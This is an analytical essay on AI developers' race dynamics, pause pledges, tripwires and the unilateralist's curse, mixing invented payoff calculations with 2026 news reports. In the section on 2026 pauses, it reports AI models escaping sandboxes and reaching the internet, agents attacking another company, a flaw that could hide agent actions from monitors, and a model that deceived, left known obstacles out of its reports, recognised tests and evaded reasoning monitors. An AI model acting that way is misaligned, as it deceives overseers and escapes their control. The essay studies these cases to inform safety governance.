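Competition can lead a company to delay its launch so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition*. A premature race becomes more likely when companies use similar technology. A developer should consider whether its rival is hurrying to be first or waiting for someone else to take the risk, because a rival that is waiting may launch only after the developer does.

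### Whether companies could restrain each other in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take these remarks to suggest that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did. If so, the leaders see themselves in something like an assurance game.

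In July, employees of leading AI companies called for slower progress in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei took up the phrase in September and proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

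Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a great idea and promised that "we will do the same". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold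 new capabilities from the public. Withholding a product reduces misuse, but it doesn't address dangers that arise during development, such as a system escaping from the laboratory.

In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Axios reported that the United States and China also agreed that month to hold a dialogue about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could prevent an accident from leading to war, but it doesn't let either country check whether the other has slowed down.

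By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed training its next model, and Amodei was proposing laws to govern the pace of development. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had not necessarily rejected the plan, because Amodei defines pacing as taking adequate time for safety, which companies can do while they continue to train and release models.

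Companies also find it hard to restrain each other when they haven't agreed on what slowing down requires. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company either continues or stops, so its rival knows what to look for. In 2026 the leading companies agreed that they should go more slowly, but not on how slowly. Evaluators inside a company can check that it is following its own stated practices, as Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But until companies agree on a common limit, those evaluators can't tell a rival whether the company is doing its share. The companies had begun to make their conduct visible, but they had little reason to trust developers in rival countries.

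### The case against slowing down

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". This assumes the world would be worth very little if a rival country built advanced AI first. If that world were worth 40, the example developer should wait only if the chance of being overtaken was below 13%. Even with an estimate that low, the developer should use a long lead for safety work, because it can wait with little risk of being overtaken.

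Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he also thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. A company that slows down alone could therefore fall behind an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up.

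Amodei's plan may make an agreement with China harder to reach, because he wants to keep restrictions on advanced chips while the United States and China negotiate. The restrictions lengthen the American lead, which leaves more time for safety work. But Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and preserve American dominance. If Chinese officials believe this, they have less reason to expect the United States to keep an agreement.

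Other critics distrust the people who would enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Freedom Bunker's readers, in effect, that Amodei had worried about aligning AI and forgotten about aligning the officials with power to shut it down. He also fears that large companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. The danger is real, and a consequentialist has to count it. But a company can have selfish reasons to support a good rule. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, for example, rules that bind every company relieve each of the pressure to sacrifice safety. The developer should judge a rule by its effects, including its effect on who holds power.

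Some politicians oppose a slowdown because they think it doesn't go far enough. The American legislators Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A consequentialist who expects safety research to succeed would prefer a ban that ends when it does, because never building advanced AI would be a loss even on the impersonal view, for the reasons given earlier. One who expects the research to fail has more reason to support a permanent ban.

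### What a developer can do

Stopping alone makes sense for the example developer if the chance of being overtaken is below 32%, and the chance will often be higher than that when companies are only a few months apart. But stopping may change that chance. If the rival has a 50% chance of building first, waiting is worth 81, and the developer should build now. If a visible stop would lower that chance to 25%, waiting is worth 86.5 and becomes the better choice.

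The stop can have this effect only if rivals can easily check it. A promise to "prioritise safety" gives them nothing to verify. A developer could instead pledge not to start a training run above a stated size before a stated date, and let embedded evaluators report any breach directly to its rivals. It might also move its researchers and computing power to safety work, which would make the commitment more convincing and the pause more useful.

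If the developer won't stop alone, it can offer to stop for as long as its rivals do. It gives up very little by offering, because it can still build now if the rivals refuse. The offer also lets the developer do what Regan asked of cooperators, which is to find out who else is willing to cooperate before choosing a plan.

The harder problem is a rival that accepts and then cheats. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the rival will secretly continue and launch first. Without monitoring, the agreement is worth:

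0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 70 = 83.2

The developer should therefore build now. But suppose that monitoring would catch three out of four breaches early enough for the developer to launch its present design first, which is worth 85. The agreement is then worth:

0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × (0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 70) = 87.7

With that much monitoring, the agreement is better than building now as long as the chance of cheating is below about 65%. The monitoring has to give enough warning, but it doesn't have to be perfect or even discourage cheating. The fallback is still bad, since the developer would be launching an untested design with a 15% risk. If the developer could finish a quick test first, or persuade a government to stop the rival, the agreement would be worth more.

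Binding rules are most useful in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company would break an agreement even if it trusted the other. A rule can help even if it leaves some reason to build. In the second payoff table, a rule that reduced the value of building by 2 would lower the value of building alone from 85 to 83. Each company would then prefer to wait if the other did, because waiting together is worth 83.5. To make waiting best even when the other company builds, the rule would have to reduce the value of building by more than 7.5.

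A fine might not deter a consequentialist developer, which would see it as moving money from one useful owner to another. It would work better on a company that wanted profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed legal liability can deter companies from launching unsafe systems even if the worst disaster would leave nobody to sue, because the same faults also cause smaller disasters. Zvi agrees with Amodei that new regulation shouldn't weaken liability, and adds that liability alone isn't enough.

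A government power to block launches would apply to a company whether or not it would hold back on its own. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could then block models that posed unacceptable risks. To guard against abuse, he would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

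His November proposal adds a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. A law that applied to every American company would let each of them wait without falling behind the others. But it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and a 90-day delay per model could erase a lead of six to twelve months after two to four models.

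## Relying on one's own restraint later

Most developers of advanced AI plan to build now and stop if danger appears. This plan depends on a decision they will have to make later, when they are closer to success and have more to lose by stopping.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers discuss this problem using a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described in 1986, based on an earlier one by Holly Smith. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, even though he could. That would be worse than declining and letting someone else review the book.

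The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out two views of what he should do. Both sides agree that he could write the review but would not write it if he accepted. Actualists judge an act by what the person would actually do afterward, so they think he should decline. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is the first step of the best course he could complete.

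The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to accept even if someone would die because he accepted and then failed to write. They reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, but a conditional obligation to decline if he won't write. In practice, they concede most of the argument with this reply, since a developer that expects to ignore its own warnings needs to know what to do given that it will ignore them.

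Critics object that actualism lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, but actualism seems to imply that he should kill one today. Similarly, a company that would ignore any warning could give that fact as its reason for not testing at all.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, answer that Procrastinate ought to decline but also ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they point out that his reason to decline is that he wouldn't write, so if he did accept and write, he would have no reason to decline. As *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains, they also separate how to value options from which options to compare. Declining is better than accepting,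 but accepting and writing is the best complete course of action. This explains how he can avoid doing wrong, but not how he should answer the invitation.

Securitism, a middle view, holds that what a person should do depends on what he can secure by deciding now. Suppose he is asked to write a review. If a firm decision today would get it written, he should accept. If he would put it off whatever he decided today, he should treat his later conduct as he would treat another person's. This view suits an AI developer because someone else, such as a new chief executive, may later decide whether to stop.

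The debate usually assumes there is already a fact about what someone would freely do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think the future is open. Either way, a developer can't be certain what it will do later, so it has to estimate how likely it is to stop.

### Whether the developer would obey its test

Recall the example developer's plan to wait, test its design at a cost of 2, and hold at 60 if the design fails. Suppose that the test catches half of unsafe designs and never fails a safe one. Let b be the chance that the developer obeys a bad result:

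EV(wait and test) = 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 0.5 × b × 60 − 2 = 83 + 4.5b

Building at once is worth 85, so waiting is better only if b is at least 2/4.5, or about 44%. With a perfect test, 22% would be enough, so a better test can make up for weaker resolve.

A possibilist would value the plan at 87.5, because the developer could obey. An actualist developer that knew it would never obey would value the plan at 83 and launch the untested design immediately. It would then be treating its own recklessness as a reason to launch sooner, which is what critics of actualism object to.

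But doubts about one's own restraint don't always favour launching. Suppose a developer rates the present at 90 and has a perfect test. It values holding at 90 and the plan at 83 + 13.5b, where b is the probability that it would obey a bad result. It should start the plan only if b is at least 52%, and otherwise hold.

A consequentialist might still launch a design that failed the test, because real tests can fail safe designs. If the test never did, a failure would prove the design unsafe, and anyone who still cared about the outcome would stop. But if it also failed 10% of safe designs, a failed design would have a 47% chance of being unsafe. Launching it would be worth about 53 and holding would be worth 60, so the developer should still stop. If its executives had come to rate the present at 50, however, they would launch. People who stand to gain a fortune from a launch may find reasons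 to lower their rating of the present.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the required safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

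Anthropic removed this pledge in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
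- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The company does not promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind. The leading developers are often only a few months apart, so the company may well be in that position.

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place, and that governments had moved slowly. It could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat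 their purpose. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition".

Anthropic had also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

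Such ambiguity makes a pledge to stop less reliable. Suppose a quarter of the unsafe designs that the example developer's test catches give a clear warning and the rest give an ambiguous one. If the developer obeys every clear warning but only one in five ambiguous ones, it obeys 40% of these warnings, just short of the 44% it needs.

Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitment. Some conclude that AI companies' safety pledges are worthless, and ask why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

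That conclusion goes too far. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025, and says it has applied safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also announced the change openly, and says the situation it feared, in which one company pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the pledge. It kept to its policy while the sacrifice was reasonable, then removed the pledge before keeping it required a much larger one. A developer's past compliance is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a much larger loss.

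### The pauses of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Axios, the pause on training aimed at deployment lasted two weeks. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. A company under commercial pressure can evidently interrupt valuable work. But OpenAI did so after its agents had attacked another company, when carrying on might have damaged its reputation more than stopping did. The pause doesn't show that OpenAI would stop because of a worrying test result known only inside the company.

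OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The agents had escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet, though OpenAI said it found no easy way for them to do so while hiding their activity from its monitors.

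The company used that pause to find and fix real faults, but OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The pause also lasted only eleven days, a short time even in a close race, so it is little evidence of whether a company would stop for six months while a rival overtook it.

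In late September, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dropped its plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Internal tests had found problems with safety, alignment and how the model handled tasks without proper authorisation (Gizchina, *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

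Of these cases, this one comes closest to the example developer's test, because OpenAI acted on a bad result from its own tests and gave up a product it had planned to sell. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and develop a replacement, so it lost much less than it would have by giving up on advanced AI.

OpenAI has since released that replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Yet the safety report for GPT-6.2, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because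 he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. These comparisons are with GPT-6, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the faults that made it hold back GPT-6.1.

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading publicly, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by about six weeks, until January. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to protect its models better against theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the delays as costly, so new shareholders didn't prevent the company from giving up some income.

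But Amodei also said that the delay was a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would act on a bad test result, or how shareholders would react to a pause with no end date. Zvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. The company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

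These cases don't show how often companies act on bad results, because outsiders usually hear about pauses but not about ignored warnings. Four pauses would be reassuring if there had been five warnings, but not if there had been fifty. Anthropic's delay does show that a company may hold back even when no pledge requires it.

### Making later restraint credible

A developer that doubts its future restraint can do something about it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and give his spare money to charity tomorrow. He won't give the money unless he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilists allow him to play the games, because he could still give the money tomorrow. Actualists think he should read Singer. Likewise, a developer that follows actualism should take steps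 now that make it more likely to stop later.

If the example developer would heed only 40% of bad results, waiting is worth 84.8 and building now is worth 85, so it should build now. If it could bind itself to heed 80%, waiting would be worth 86.6. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.6 to bind itself in this way.

A developer could give outside evaluators the power to block a launch or the end of a pause. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only for highly capable models, and only when the company has removed important information from its published risk report. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their criticisms, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the decision. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already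 pose, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

Public criticism makes a warning harder to ignore. A veto would be stronger, but it would also cause delays and give more people access to the company's secrets. Evaluators might block too many launches, because people would blame them for a disaster but seldom for delayed benefits.

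A law can bind a company even after its leaders change. According to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Publication makes it easier to catch a company breaking its own rules, but a law that required a company to stop would restrain it more. However, legislators may take years to correct a badly chosen threshold.

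A developer can also set public tripwires, conditions under which it promises to stop. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders recommends writing these down in advance, along with a plan for stopping. He worked at OpenAI for three years and was there when it drafted its policy on dangerous capabilities. The first draft didn't say whether the company would release a system at the highest risk level, "Critical", and a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. After Saunders and others objected, OpenAI promised not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers when deciding whether a system was safe enough.

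OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks and released it with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. A tripwire with an exception for adequate safeguards therefore depends on who judges whether they are adequate. Tripwires work best when they are tied to events that are hard to dispute, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. But such tripwires may stop harmless work and miss dangers nobody foresaw.

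Limiting investors' control could make it easier for a company to accept a loss. At OpenAI, a committee of the non-profit foundation's board oversees safety decisions. But such arrangements can fail under pressure, as when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Investors with less control may also provide less money. If this reduced the example developer's chance of beating its rival from 40% to 35%, the developer would lose 0.75 points in expectation, which is 5% of the 15 points by which its launch would be safer than the rival's.

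It may be easier to make stopping less expensive. Saunders thinks a company could realistically stop making its models more capable while continuing to sell them and making them more reliable. It would still have income and could keep its staff. But rivals with better models might gradually take its customers, so this approach makes a short pause much easier than a long one.

Employees can also help if they are free to report broken promises. Saunders says OpenAI once threatened departing staff with the loss of valuable shares if they criticised the company, a practice it later took steps to reverse. Anthropic promises that its agreements won't prevent current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Such a promise has few drawbacks, though false or careless accusations could damage a company.

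### Room to revise a pledge

A pledge that nobody can revise may be worse than no pledge, because people learn more about the technology after they make the pledge. Suppose the example developer's test catches half of unsafe designs but also fails 10% of safe ones. The table uses invented figures to compare three arrangements for lifting a stop after a failed test, with building now worth 85.

| Who can lift a stop | Safe designs that failed and are then released | Unsafe designs that failed and are then released | Value of waiting |
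|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None | 84.1 |
| The company, under commercial pressure | All | 60% | 84.8 |
| Independent reviewers | 75% | 10% | 86.2 |

The developer gives up too many safe designs under the first arrangement and releases too many unsafe ones under the second. Waiting is better than building now only with independent review, and only if the reviewers can tell safe designs from unsafe ones fairly well.

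Anthropic had good reason to want flexibility. It now thinks fixed lists of controls for future models are too rigid, and it issued three further versions of its policy between April and May 2026. The board approves each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the change by the day it takes effect. A company with such a rule can therefore weaken a safeguard and act on the change the same day.

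A developer could let stricter rules take effect immediately but require six months' notice before weakening any rule. It could still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't drop a rule on the day a design failed a test. However, a mistaken rule would stay in force for six more months, while people who might have benefited from a safe launch continued to wait.

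## Rules to keep even when one's own estimate says otherwise

A developer may one day calculate that lying to a regulator or breaking an agreement with a rival would lead to the best outcome. A consequentialist still has three reasons, all based on outcomes, not to act on every such calculation. First, when several developers can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Second, money, status and loyalty bias a developer's estimates. Third, other people cooperate only with those they can trust.

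### The unilateralist's curse

The winner of an auction has often paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar problem among people who care only about the common good. If any one of them can take an action alone, whether it happens depends on the highest estimate of its value.

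Suppose that five developers could each launch advanced AI, and that launching is truly worth −1 compared with not launching. Each estimates this value with a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer wrongly favours launching if its error is above 1, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that at least one of the five does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%

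With two developers the chance is 29%, and with ten it is 82%. No developer in this example is greedy or reckless, and each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb.

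The 58% figure depends on the developers' errors being independent. In practice, developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance of a bad launch would be 16% however many developers there were.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias the curse creates. The table compares several ways of deciding for the same five developers. The last column is for a launch that is truly worth +1.

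| How the five decide | Chance that a bad launch goes ahead | Chance that a good launch goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One of them, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Each launches only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any one of them can veto | Almost 0% | 42% |

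In this table, sharing evidence works best, but rivals may not want to share it, and some of it may be dangerous to spread. People can also disagree even after hearing the same facts.

A developer that can't consult the others can still require a higher estimate before it acts. It should ask what it would believe if all the others had studied the question and declined, because its own choice determines whether anyone launches only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for projects that are worth zero on average and whose true values vary as much as the estimates err. Each person should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard errors when two people can act, or above 1 standard error when four can.

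The example developer estimates that building now beats holding by 25. If that estimate has a standard error of 25, the bar is 13.5 when one other company could build and 25 when three others could. The developer clears the bar easily in the first case and only just reaches it in the second. The bar applies when the decision determines whether anyone builds at all. If a rival would build regardless, the developer goes back to comparing its own launch with the rival's.

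A group that decides by vote must first settle who can vote. A vote limited to those able to launch excludes everyone who decided long ago that the technology was too dangerous and never learned to build it. Most people who think advanced AI shouldn't exist don't run AI companies, so a vote among companies would lean towards launching. Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding anyone who would ignore the result, because it seems unfair to let people vote on a rule for others that they wouldn't follow themselves.

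Existing laws can settle the matter too, but only within a country. If each country sets its own rules, the most optimistic country decides. Scientists have sometimes created their own procedure. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, adds that institutions can also make it rarer for one party to be able to act alone. Requiring a licence to train very large models would do this, because no company could then go ahead on its own judgement.

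In the last row of the table, everyone has a veto, which creates the opposite problem. The most pessimistic estimate decides, and more than half of good launches never happen. The same problem arises in the United Nations Security Council when one of the five permanent members sincerely misjudges a good resolution and vetoes it.

The curse also applies to drastic acts meant to stop others from launching. If ten groups could each sabotage a data centre, and doing so is truly worth −1, the same arithmetic gives an 82% chance that at least one will try. The group most frightened of AI would then decide for everyone, just as the most hopeful developer would decide on a launch.

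*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle of conformity. Its best evidence comes from Bostrom and colleagues, who concede that much of what people now recognise as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They also suggest that people in the past deferred too much to authority, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

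That last reply matters most for AI. Companies racing to be first are unlikely to defer too much. Societies also survived the mavericks who were wrong, such as Thomas Austin, who started a plague of rabbits in Australia by releasing a dozen or two in 1859. If a developer is wrong about advanced AI, there may be no survivors to learn from the mistake.

### When everyone errs in the same direction

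Pooling estimates reduces random errors but not shared biases. If money and ambition raise all five developers' estimates by 1, a launch truly worth −1 looks neutral on average, and each developer favours it half the time. If each acts on its own estimate, the chance that at least one launches is 97%. A majority vote would still approve the launch half the time.

A little wishful thinking could change the example developer's choice. At its real risk of 15%, testing first is worth 92 and building now is worth 85. If its executives persuade themselves that the risk is only 3%, building now looks worth 97 and testing first 96.8, so they skip the test.

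Häggström lists several motives that could have this effect, including commercial incentives and a company culture of "we can handle it". He also notes that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal and distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to both Anthropic and xAI. Each group may have had good reasons, but the belief that the technology is safest in one's own hands is also a flattering reason to build it.

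This bias can arise without greed. Saunders thinks that people who have spent years building a system and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. He wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in any decision that risks disaster. He also wants the estimated benefits to be much larger than the harms, perhaps ten times as large, because a developer who estimates that benefits exceed harms by only a tenth could easily be wrong by more than that.

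For the example developer, a safe launch gains 40 over the present and a catastrophe loses 60. If p is the risk, a tenfold margin requires:

40 × (1 − p) ≥ 10 × 60 × p

p ≤ 6.25%

At a 15% risk, the margin is less than fourfold, so the developer should wait. If the risk falls 20% a year, it would reach 6.25% after about four years. At the best launch date under the earlier timing model, the risk is 4.4%, which would also pass this test.

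Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, offers an evolutionary explanation of such biases. People sincerely believe they are acting for the good of the group, but once they act, other evolved tendencies lead them to serve themselves. Revolutionaries who despised corrupt rulers end up behaving like them without having planned to. Yudkowsky concludes that people should distrust any reasoning of their own that permits harm for a good end, since they would probably find it convincing whether or not it was sound.

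An example with invented figures shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a company's leaders consider seizing power on 1,000 occasions, and it would be best on 10 of them. They recognise 9 of those 10, but also mistake a tenth of the other 990, or 99, for genuine cases. They will then favour seizing power 108 times and be right 9 times, about 8%.

Critics question the evolutionary explanation because nobody has shown that power triggers a special tendency to become corrupt. Perhaps powerful people behave as they always did, but the favours for friends that made someone a good friend as a builder make him corrupt as a minister. Even if the critics are right, the rule against seizing power still holds, because ordinary favouritism does far more damage when nobody can stop it. People whose careers depend on warning about AI may also be biased towards caution, so they shouldn't decide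 alone either.

### What trust is worth

A consequentialist with excellent intentions can still be a poor partner if everyone knows she will break her word whenever her calculations favour it. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* gives the standard example of a doctor who could kill one patient and use her organs to save two others. If doctors did this, people would stop trusting them, and many more would die. A "naive" consequentialist overlooks this loss of trust and counts only the two lives saved.

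*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* compares two surgeons. Andrew finds murdering a patient unthinkable. Bob would never do it either, but only because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would prefer Andrew as their surgeon, because Bob might misjudge that risk or correctly judge that it is zero in their case. Bob would therefore do more good if he could acquire Andrew's aversion to murder.

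Bob could pretend, and he might succeed for a while, but people are fairly good at reading one another's motives, and over the years they would have many chances to notice. It is less clear how Bob could change himself permanently, or prove that he had. A company can't feel an aversion, but it can hire people who do and avoid punishing them when they object.

In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes a way to count the loss of trust. He compares the consequences of each option as usual, but imagines that choosing an option makes everyone know he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is thinking of revealing a friend's secret, he counts the harm of the friend never having confided in him.

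People don't learn about a developer's choices in advance, so they form their expectations from his past conduct, his reputation, the behaviour of people like him and their own reading of his character. Christiano thinks that being trustworthy improves nearly all of these. He also argues that a small chance of being caught weakens the reason to be trustworthy less than one might expect. If a regulator has a 50% chance of discovering a hidden test result, a penalty of 10 gives an expected loss of 5. If the chance is 5%, the penalty must be 100 to deter the developer equally. People also judge cheating more harshly when the cheat expected to get away with it.

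If nobody monitors the companies, an agreement with its rival to wait is worth more to the example developer than building now only if each side's chance of cheating is below 32%. Suppose the rival sees the situation the same way, and thinks the developer is 40% likely to cheat because it always follows its latest estimate. The rival will refuse, and both will build, which is worth 85 or less to each. If the rival instead puts the chance at 10%, the agreement is worth 89.8 to it. A reputation for keeping agreements can therefore be worth nearly 5 points to each company, because it lets them reach an agreement.

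### Two levels of moral thinking

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare explained how someone can judge everything by outcomes and still live by rules. *Richard Hare* describes his view that people think about morality at two levels. At the intuitive level they follow principles such as not stealing. At the critical level they work out what is best, and so which principles they should have.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare imagined an "archangel", who always thinks critically and never favours himself or his friends, and a "prole", who can only follow rules. According to *Philosophers*, Hare thought that real people need both kinds of thinking but aren't very good at the archangel's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* adds that he came to ask what sort of person he should bring up his children to be, instead of what sort he should be himself. A company's founders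 face much the same question about the staff who will make its decisions after them.

Building advanced AI is an awkward case for this theory. According to *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare thought critical thinking was necessary when principles conflict, or when a case is so unusual that the principles may not fit it. Advanced AI is a highly unusual case, so it seems to call for critical thinking. But the people deciding whether to launch it will be rushed and have a great deal to gain, which will make them least able to do that thinking well.

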